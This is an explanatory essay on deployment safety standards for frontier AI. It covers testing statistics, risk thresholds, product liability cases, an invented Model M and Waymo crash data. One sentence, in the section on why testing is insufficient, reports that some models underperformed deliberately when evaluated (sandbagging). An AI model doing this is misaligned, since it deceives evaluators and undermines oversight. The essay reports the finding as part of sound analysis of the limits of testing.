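# How safe an advanced AI system must be before it is deployed

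## What does "safe enough to deploy" mean for an AI system?

A developer deploys an AI system externally when it opens the system to customers or the public, and internally when its own staff begin to rely on the system for their work. Before either step, someone has to judge whether the harm the system might cause or enable is small enough to accept. This judgement is hardest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the same model may answer medical questions, write software and explain chemistry to millions of people, a very few of whom want to hurt others.

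No useful system is free of risk, so "safe" here means safe enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk". This is a fair definition, but it leaves open how much risk is unacceptable and what to compare it with.

### Who decides

The decision to deploy a system externally rests mainly with its developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Under the version in force since July, staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,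 an independent body that elects directors, normally hear of the decision afterwards. They must explicitly approve it when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

Governments have a smaller role. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers give the government up to 30 days with a model for cybersecurity review before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. The White House settled the details in August, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, but had not published them by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement as a "de facto"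 licensing system, although on paper a developer can decline the review and still release its model.

Internal deployment gets less attention than public release and may deserve more. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and notes that such a system often runs with fewer safeguards than the public version. For research, companies use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Staff may be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, and the model may have permission to change code or start training runs. If something goes wrong, no customers, journalists or competitors are there to notice. Internal use also shapes the next public model, because developers increasingly use their best systems to do AI research.

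Outsiders often can't tell who approves a model for internal use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a review of how AI developers handle risk, found that outsiders know far less about internal decisions than about public releases, and cited researchers who suspect that many companies have no real procedure for them. There is also no standard way to report on models used internally, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days to publish an analysis if it determines that an internal model could pose risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research well beyond those it has already analysed in public. The model may already be in use by then. Since developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, the earliest decision about a model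 tends to be the one outsiders know least about.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Developers test models before release by sending them prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour and scoring the answers. Finding no harmful answers is reassuring, but how much depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026) works out this relation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

Suppose a developer wants to tell a dangerous model, which answers harmfully at a rate *p*, from an acceptable one, which does so half as often. The developer runs *n* independent prompts and sees no harmful answer. That result multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by

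[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*.

AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts. If a dangerous model gives harmful answers at a rate *p* of 1 in 100, a clean run through all 520 cuts by about fourteenfold the odds that the model is dangerous, which is strong evidence. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall by only 23 per cent, and someone who started at even odds should still put the chance of a dangerous model at about 44 per cent. Halving the odds takes about 1.4/*p* clean prompts, so a developer that can run at most 100,000 prompts can halve them only if *p* is about 1 in 72,000 or higher. A model that answered 100 million questions a year at that rate would give about 1,400 harmful answers.

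Kaur still considers tests useful. Existing test sets are large enough for common harms, and for rare harms a skilled attack can provide far more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. If a team of testers could break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one only one time in ten, a single failed attempt would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Those success rates are illustrative, and a real team would need a way to know its own.

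The calculation also assumes that a model behaves in use as it does in testing, which is often untrue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between the two settings. It reports that some error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, and that models in some experiments underperformed when they were being evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers also cannot look for failures that nobody has thought of.

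In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI with aerospace, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, and the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the argument. On this view, developers should address safety throughout a model's development, because it is too late to start when the model is finished.

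Even if a perfect test showed that an AI system would cause, for example, one death per million uses, the developer would still have to decide whether to accept that risk.

### The terms of the decision

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, a definition Ziosi and colleagues take from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writing safety standards. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that kills 5,000 people comes to 5 expected deaths a year. Expected harm makes risks easy to compare, but it hides the difference between this hazard and one that reliably kills five people every year.

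Inherent risk is the risk before safeguards are applied, and residual risk is what remains afterward. A deployment decision is about residual risk, so it depends on whether the safeguards hold, which is a serious concern for AI. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition, reported in 2025, that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

Absolute risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a system, whatever other systems do. Marginal risk is how much the system changes total risk compared with a stated baseline, which can be a situation, a person or another product. It is negative when a new system replaces something riskier. European transport regulators already use a test of this type, which requires that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. AI developers have no agreed baseline. Some compare a model with human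 performance, others with the world before such models existed, with their own previous model or with a rival's. The same model can therefore look harmless or alarming, and a claim about marginal risk means little until its author names the baseline. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for arguments that compare a system with other AI systems.

Capability thresholds also differ from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has one for models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, stated as a likelihood and severity. As an illustration, Buhl and colleagues set it at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

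Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, partly because testers can check an ability more easily than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. But ability is only a proxy for risk. The harm from a model's knowledge of chemistry depends on how many people want to misuse it, what else they would need and who might stop them, and testing the model doesn't measure any of these factors.

A developer's thresholds usually appear in its safety framework, a published policy on how it assesses severe risks and decides whether to train or deploy a model. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of them used capability thresholds.

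A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that one system is safe enough for a stated use, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into the objective (for instance, that risk stays below a threshold), the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own framework and also explain why doing so keeps risk acceptable.

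Nuclear and aviation companies have long written safety cases, but the method may not transfer easily to AI. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers have borrowed the name but concentrate on the moment of release, whereas an established safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Ziosi and colleagues add that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks, of which frontier AI probably has many. A safety case gives a developer a disciplined way to argue that a risk is below a threshold, but someone has to set that threshold before the case can be written.

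### What product law contributes

Courts have long faced a similar problem with ordinary goods. Product liability law makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, and American law, as the American Law Institute restated it in 1998, recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of thousands. A design defect is a danger in the design itself that the maker should have avoided, so every item has it. A warning defect is a failure to give users reasonable instructions or warnings. Design matters most for the deployment of AI. Copies of a model are identical, so a harmful answer rarely comes from a faulty copy and usually results from choices about training and safeguards that affect every user. Warnings do little for the victims of someone else's misuse, who never see them,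 and ISO/IEC Guide 51 ranks information for users last among the ways to reduce risk, after safer design and protective devices. Developers, like courts, need a test of when a design is safe enough, but they have to apply it before an injury rather than after one.

### Four standards

Four such tests are in use or under discussion, and they can disagree about the same system.

- Under the user-expectation standard, a system is safe enough if it is at least as safe as its ordinary users expect.
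- Under the human-baseline standard, it is safe enough if it does a task with no more harm than the people who would otherwise do it.
- Under the alternative-design standard, it is safe enough if no feasible change to its design would have reduced the harm at an acceptable cost and loss of usefulness.
- Under the absolute standard, it is safe enough if its residual risk stays below a fixed limit, whatever its benefits and whatever the alternatives.

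The user-expectation and alternative-design standards come from design-defect law. Aviation and nuclear power regulators apply absolute numerical limits.

### Model M

An invented example makes the four standards easier to compare. Model M does not exist, and its numbers are assumptions chosen for simple arithmetic.

M answers 100 million medical questions a year and makes 1 serious error per 1,000 answers. Human advisers would make 2 per 1,000 on the same questions. In both cases, 1 in 1,000 serious errors is fatal.

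| Who answers | Serious errors a year | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human advisers | 200,000 | 200 |
| Model M | 100,000 | 100 |

M therefore avoids 100 deaths a year, provided that everyone who asks M would otherwise have asked a human adviser.

M also contains information that a malicious user could use for mass killing. Without a filter on its answers, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that someone uses M to cause a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people. The developer can add a filter now or wait for a better one.

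| Version of M | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | None |
| Available filter | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $20 million a year |
| Better filter | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | Six months' wait |

The catastrophe has an inherent likelihood of 1 in 1,000 and a residual likelihood of 1 in 10,000 with the available filter. In medical advice, M's absolute risk is 100 deaths a year, and its marginal risk is minus 100, meaning 100 fewer deaths a year than with human advisers. The table gives only the absolute risk of the catastrophe. The marginal risk would depend on what the attacker could have done without M, for example with a rival model.

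The 100 deaths that M prevents in medicine and the 100 expected deaths from misuse without a filter are equal only as averages. The medical benefit comes every year and is spread over many patients. The catastrophe most likely won't happen in a given year, or even a given decade, but if it does, it will kill 100,000 people at once.

A real developer would know much less. It could measure the medical error rate fairly well, because if 1 in 1,000 answers contains a serious error, checking a few hundred thousand answers would find hundreds of them. But it could not measure a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that a stranger commits mass murder. It would have to calculate that figure from estimates of how many people would try, how far M would help them and how often the filter would stop them. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is as large as the difference between one row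 of the table and the next.

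## Should an AI system be as safe as its users expect?

People decide how careful to be partly based on how safe they think a product is. A driver who trusts the brakes follows the car ahead more closely, and a patient who trusts a chatbot's answer may not call a doctor. If a product is less safe than its users believe, they skip precautions they would take if they knew the real risk. This is the best reason for judging a product by its users' expectations. American courts adopted such a rule, the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

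### The American test

The test goes back to section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American injury law that the American Law Institute published in 1965. Section 402A makes sellers liable for defective products that are "unreasonably dangerous". In comment i, the drafters define this as more dangerous than the ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community commonly knows about the product. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong quotes one of their examples, whiskey. Good whiskey is not unreasonably dangerous just because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows it does, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fuel oil is unreasonably dangerous.

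A problem with comment i is that a product passes if everybody knows it is dangerous. The Supreme Court of California rejected this result in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground. When the load seemed to tip, he jumped clear and was hit by a falling piece of lumber. The loader had no seat belt, roll bar or stabilising arms, and the experts disagreed about whether it needed them. The court held that a design is defective if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. It also held that a product that meets expectations may still be defective if the dangers of its design outweigh the benefits. In the court's words, the Restatement had treated expectations as a "ceiling" on the manufacturer's responsibility when they should be a "floor". A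 lawn mower with an unguarded hole could therefore be defective even though any buyer could see the hole.

Sixteen years later, in *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court of California narrowed the test. A driver's Camaro had collided with a skidding car, and a front wheel broke loose and smashed the floor into her feet, breaking both ankles. The trial judge had told the jury that it could find a defect by asking what an ordinary consumer would expect. The Supreme Court called this a mistake, but a harmless one, and she kept her award of $1.65 million. The court reasoned that an ordinary driver has "no idea" how a car should perform in every foreseeable accident. The test applies only where everyday experience lets a jury conclude that the design fell below the minimum safety its users assume. For example, drivers assume that a car won't explode while idling at a stoplight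 or catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. When a car fails that badly, the manufacturer cannot defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise.

General Motors wanted the court to abolish the test. It argued that consumers' opinions are unstable and often unreasonable, that consumers know little about how safe a complex product can be, and that a jury looking at one injured person will forget that a design has to serve every user in every situation. The court replied that people still have legitimate expectations about minimum safety, and that limiting the test to matters of common experience answers the main objections.

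That limit makes the consumer expectations test hard to apply to new technology, as the California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) illustrates. Four days after buying a Tesla Model X, Mallory Harcourt left the key fob in the car with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in and drove the car into her. It had no start button, so he only had to press the brake and move the shifter. Harcourt relied on consumer expectations alone, arguing that nobody expects a toddler to be able to start a car. The court accepted that this might be true and still ruled against her. Most injuries surprise the person who suffers them, so if surprise were enough, every product would have a design defect. The court doubted that people have any common assumptions about how cars should guard against toddlers. Even if they did, those assumptions might not apply to a car with so many unfamiliar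 features.

The consumer expectations test would still apply to some failures of AI systems. If a user tells an assistant to tidy one folder and it erases the whole disk, a jury needs no expert to see that something is wrong. But few people have a clear idea of how long a model should resist a manipulative user, or how often it may misread a list of symptoms. Those questions are closer to the rare side effect of a drug or the strength of a car's roof in a rollover, and California courts have refused to apply the test to either. Courts will have to decide which AI failures the test covers, since people are already suing over chatbots whose teenage users harmed themselves.

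### The safety a person is entitled to expect

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. What people are entitled to expect may differ from what they do expect. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and its 1985 predecessor still covers older ones. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, follows the original wording, "after 9 December 2026", which was corrected in May 2026 to include products launched on that day.

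Software counts as a product under the European Union's directive, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, name AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers. The directive exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. It also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, which may make it unclear whether a chatbot's answers are covered. A developer could argue that a wrong medical answer is only information. An injured user could reply that the software produced the answer, and that the recitals say software can cause damage "through its execution".

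Courts must weigh all the circumstances, including nine that the directive lists. Among these are how the maker presents the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its intended users' needs, the safety and cybersecurity rules that apply to it, any recall, and the effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. Another is whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, does so. The two that matter most for AI are any ability to learn or acquire new features after release and the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control. A developer that can still update its model has not given up control, so it cannot rely on how safe the model seemed at launch. If it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, it remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

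A better product on the market does not by itself prove that an older one is defective. The recitals justify this rule on grounds of consumer choice and innovation. It particularly protects AI developers, who replace their models often and could otherwise have each new release used as evidence against the one before. Warnings give developers less protection. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every conceivable side effect, so a line under the chat window telling users to check important answers would not be enough to make a defective chatbot safe.

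The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is hard to do against the developer of a complex model. The directive therefore shifts part of the burden. A court presumes a defect if the claimant makes a plausible case and the developer then fails to disclose relevant evidence. It also presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. For this second presumption, the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut either presumption. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own.

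The words "entitled to expect" were already in the 1985 directive, and English judges have interpreted them in very different ways. *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), in the All England Law Reports, concerned patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood authority knew of the risk but had no way to screen for the virus. It argued that the public could expect all reasonably available precautions but not perfectly clean blood. According to a case summary by BIICL, a London law institute, it also pointed out that, unlike a commercial producer, it could not stop supplying the product. The judge ruled against it. Lord Hunt, a health minister, told the UK Parliament (2001) that the judge had found the public was entitled to blood that was 100 per cent safe, and that it made no difference that doctors knew of the risk or that it could not be avoided.

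Few patients in the 1980s can have had a considered view about the purity of donated blood, so the judge was deciding what they had a right to rather than reporting their opinions. A court that does this needs some basis other than users' opinions, and later judges chose a different one. The High Court of Justice's *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) concerned an artificial hip with a fractured component. Mr Justice Hickinbottom departed from the blood ruling and found that the hip was not defective. He treated safety as relative, as McAdams (2017) explains in *Product liability revisited*, and weighed the product's potential benefits against its risks. Crown Office Chambers' *Wilkes v DePuy International Limited* (2016) calls the judgment "seminal", though one of the chambers' barristers had won the case for the manufacturer.

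In *Gee and others v DePuy International Limited* (2018), a larger group of patients sued in the High Court over metal-on-metal artificial hips. Mrs Justice Andrews considered whether these hips were materially more likely to fail within ten years than the other artificial hips in use when they came onto the market. The patients lost because they had not shown this. By then, courts had taken the same phrase to mean perfection in one case, a balance of risks and benefits in another, and a comparison with existing products in a third.

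The blood ruling may matter less for AI than its strictness suggests. The judge treated an infected bag of blood as a non-standard product, less safe than the ordinary bags. If every copy of a model errs once in a thousand answers, as its makers' tests predicted, the model is more like an artificial hip with a known failure rate than an infected bag of blood.

### How much safer people want machines to be

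Researchers have measured people's safety expectations most carefully for self-driving cars. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of different frequencies. Some respondents judged the risks of human-driven cars and others those of self-driving cars. The researchers then compared the frequencies at which the same share of people accepted the risk from each kind of car. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents would readily accept a risk only if it was about a hundred times lower than the current risk of traffic.

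In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan used three studies with 4,566 participants in total to investigate why people demand such safe self-driving cars. They found that many people distrust algorithms in tasks that humans usually perform, and that many think they drive better than average. The second belief is enough to produce a very high demand. Someone who is confident of being among the safest tenth of drivers will see a car that beats the average driver as less safe than their own driving, whatever its measured crash rate. The researchers found both attitudes hard to change, and warned that they could delay cars that would save lives.

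These results show what people say they would accept, which is not quite what they expect of a product they already use. A person may want a car to be a hundred times safer than human drivers and still expect, correctly, that the cars on sale are less safe than that. In a survey about medical chatbots, few people would also know the baseline for comparison. Hardly any patients could say how often a doctor's advice is seriously wrong, whereas most drivers have some sense of how common crashes are.

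### Can expectations be wrong?

If a developer based its safety standard on what users expect, the standard would reflect their mistakes. Users of a new system have little experience with it, and much of what they believe about it comes from the company that sells it. An advertisement that compares a chatbot to a doctor raises their expectations, and a disclaimer lowers them, even though the system is the same.

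Bad experience can also lower users' expectations. In *Soule*, the Supreme Court of California describes a 1986 California case in which a woman had believed that her breast implants would last a lifetime without leaking. Her surgeon and another expert testified that failures were to be expected, and the court in that case upheld a finding of no defect. By the same logic, a chatbot notorious for inventing facts would have an easier test to pass than one with a good reputation. *Barker* was meant to solve this problem by making users' expectations a minimum standard, but a minimum that falls as a product's reputation gets worse offers little protection.

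Members of the public harmed by an AI system may never have used it or had any expectations about it, for example if they die in an attack that someone planned with its help. Section 402A by its terms protects only the "ultimate user or consumer". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that a court extended it to a bystander, Mrs Embs, but allowing bystanders to sue does not give them expectations for a jury to apply.

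European law answers all these objections by basing the standard on the safety people are entitled to expect rather than what they actually expect. The directive's recitals call for an objective analysis of what "the public at large" may expect, so neither an advertisement nor a bad reputation settles the matter. Anyone who suffers covered damage can claim, whether or not they used the product, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. It is unclear whether deliberate misuse is covered, because the recitals describe foreseeable use in terms of lawful and predictable behaviour. But under the recitals a cybersecurity weakness can also make a product defective, and such a weakness does harm mainly when someone exploits it. A victim might argue that a safety filter that any attacker can bypass is a weakness of the same kind.

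This reply defends the standard by changing it. The plaintiff in *Soule* proposed something similar, a hypothetical consumer who is fully informed about how safe the product should be. The court rejected the idea because a jury would then need expert evidence about risks, costs and alternatives, and the law already had a separate test for weighing those. The objection is strong because a fully informed consumer would want to know what a safer design would cost and what people would use instead, so the answer would come from the alternative-design or human-baseline standard. The English hip cases support this, since the judges reached their answers by weighing benefits and comparing products.

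Published safety standards alone won't settle how safe users can expect an AI system to be. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions and found that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case. They expect AI standards to serve mainly as evidence, because these standards are appearing before engineers have settled their methods or gained much experience of accidents. A developer that followed a standard would have a useful argument about what the public was entitled to expect, but probably not a complete defence.

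The user-expectation standard still protects people who rely on a system, which the other standards do not. If two chatbots have the same error rate, the one that sounds certain when it is guessing will do more harm, because its users won't check its answers. A developer can reduce that harm by making the model show its uncertainty and by publishing how often it is wrong. This information lets users take the precautions that are up to them, but it does not excuse an unsafe design.

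### Model M's users and everyone else

M's medical answers are the part of its work that users can best judge. If someone mentions a penicillin allergy and M recommends penicillin, an ordinary juror can see that M has failed. A missed diagnosis of a rare disease is harder to judge without a doctor's help, and M's overall error rate is even harder to judge. Someone who asks M 20 medical questions a year will get a serious error about once in 50 years, compared with once in 25 years from human advisers, and nobody could tell those rates apart from personal experience.

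The car surveys suggest what would happen if users set the limit anyway. If people wanted M to be four to five times as safe as human advisers, it could cause only 40 to 50 deaths a year. M causes 100, so it would fail. While the developer held M back, the same people would go to human advisers, and twice as many of them would die. A demand for a hundredfold improvement would allow only 2 deaths a year and could keep M off the market for much longer.

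Judges could disagree about whether M's medical advice is as safe as people are entitled to expect. A judge who compared M with existing sources of advice, much as Mrs Justice Andrews compared hips, would probably find it safe enough because it makes half as many errors as people do, but one who applied the standard from the blood case would treat every serious error as a defect.

M's users have almost no basis for judging its risk of catastrophe. M has about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe if it has no filter, and about a 99.9 per cent chance with the available filter. Users of either version would almost certainly see no catastrophe in that time, although the unfiltered version is ten times as dangerous. Most of the people at risk may not be users.

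If those people were asked what they were entitled to expect, they might well answer that no one should be able to use M for mass murder. No version of M can meet that expectation, since even with the better filter there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone will use it that way. To choose between the filters, the developer would have to compare each filter's cost with the harm it prevents, or decide how large a chance of 100,000 deaths is unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing it.

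## Is it enough to be safer than the people it replaces?

The human-baseline standard compares an AI system with the people who would otherwise do its task. The public already accepts the harm that drivers, doctors and other workers do by mistake, so replacing them with a system that does less harm seems to leave the public better off. Researchers can also count the harm done by each, and have done so most carefully for driverless cars, whose crashes they can compare with police records of crashes by human drivers.

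### Which human?

Human ability varies widely, so a system might be safer than the average person who does a task but more dangerous than a careful and competent one, an expert, or someone with better tools.

The usability researcher Nielsen argues in *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human* that AI should be measured against the average human. A patient has to choose between AI and whichever doctor is available, and on average that doctor will be average. In a remote village there may be no doctor, so the alternative to AI is no advice. That baseline is easy to beat for meningitis but harder to beat for a cold, since colds get better untreated.

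The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and British law sets a higher standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes three options that the Law Commissions, the official advisers on law reform, had put to the public: a vehicle could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed about how much safer. The department now proposes the careful and competent driver as the minimum.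 It decided against a higher standard because nobody has defined one and because extra demands could delay the safety benefits.

The United Nations has chosen a similar baseline, requiring fully driverless systems to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Its forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for these systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

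In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, appointed by the transport ministry, said the state should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human driving. The commission called this a positive balance of risks, and considered some unavoidable risk acceptable if the balance is positive. This test concerns total harm, whereas the British phrase describes how a vehicle should drive. The British act requires both, because the principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without automated vehicles.

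A baseline is only useful if someone can measure it, and nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash. Police records may show that a driver in a crash was drunk, but not how many miles people drive sober. In some tests, the robotaxi company Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because real people are attentive only some of the time and nobody records when.

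The Department for Transport therefore proposes to judge vehicles by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic laws. British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a baseline of drivers good enough to train as examiners. The weakness of this approach is that a driving test samples only a few skills. Examiners can assume a person has the rest, because someone who can merge into heavy traffic can also recognise a child in a Halloween costume, but a machine might be able to do only one of these.

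Better tools also raise the human baseline. Waymo cites a study, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, of insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Its cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90 per cent fewer than recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo's lead was so large that the choice of baseline hardly mattered, but a system with a narrow lead could be safer than older cars without being safer than new ones.

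### What the crash records show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
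| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human rate is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 85 to 99 per cent fewer crashes. Chance alone can't explain a gap that large, so the remaining doubt is whether the comparison is fair.

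Waymo's crash rate is based on the number of its vehicles involved in crashes, so the human rate it is compared with must also count vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Counting crashes would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The comparison must also cover similar roads for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes not reported to the police. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they have a large effect. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger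 (2026) use unadjusted police reports from a wider urban area and put the rate at 1.27.

Teoh and his colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body independent of Waymo. They read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about a fifth of the total. Waymo's cars were in 64 such crashes over some 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance (95 per cent confidence interval: 60 to 75 per cent). The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, although the two analyses used very different crash rates for human drivers. Each analysis applied its own definition of a crash to both Waymo's cars and human drivers, and that consistency matters more than the choice of definition.

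Percentage reductions can still mislead. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 per cent fewer in Phoenix, yet its cars have a slightly higher injury-crash rate in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) than in Phoenix (0.56). The reduction is larger in San Francisco because the human rate there is more than three times as high. Under a standard based on human drivers, the same car could be safe enough to deploy in a city where people drive badly but not in one where they drive well.

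Some of the advantage comes from robotaxis often being empty, with nobody inside to hurt, rather than from better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 167 driverless crashes and found that 28 per cent injured someone, compared with 66 per cent of human crashes. When Jang counted only robotaxis with people in them, the figure rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. Empty cars lower the share of crashes that injure someone, but most of Waymo's lead comes from having fewer crashes. Waymo also has 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

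There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't extend to other companies, which do not publish their mileage, or to snow, which those cities rarely get. Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe", because the human rate includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers.

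### How much driving is enough?

Deaths are the hardest harm to compare because they are rare. Suppose a car kills people at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. A developer that has seen no deaths can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *r* only after about

*n* = 3/*r*

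miles. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* also reports this figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the fleet would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it was at least as safe by that measure.

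The test is also easy to fail. A car as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times safer would have about a 74 per cent chance. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing a modest improvement takes far more miles, because similar death rates are hard to tell apart until there have been many deaths. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND put the distance needed to show a 20 per cent improvement at 5 billion miles. The paper criticises such estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

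Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but it still considers that too few for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't publish one. It relies on serious injuries instead. This is sensible if the ratio of serious injuries to deaths is roughly the same for its cars as for human drivers. A car that avoided almost every minor collision but occasionally failed at high speed would not meet that condition.

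Software updates are another difficulty. Many versions of Waymo's software drove the 271.3 million miles, so strictly speaking the record provides little evidence about a version released yesterday. Waymo pools the versions because separating them would leave too few crashes for each one. The problem is worse for developers of language models, since a new model may differ from the last one much more than a software update changes a car.

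Most of this evidence also came after the cars were on the road. Waymo acknowledges that it can use its crash record to check earlier release decisions but not to replace them. Before each release, it relies on a safety case and internal testing.

### Testing AI against professionals

General-purpose AI is harder to compare with people because nobody records the mistakes of doctors, lawyers or programmers as thoroughly as the police record crashes. Researchers usually give people and models the same test instead.

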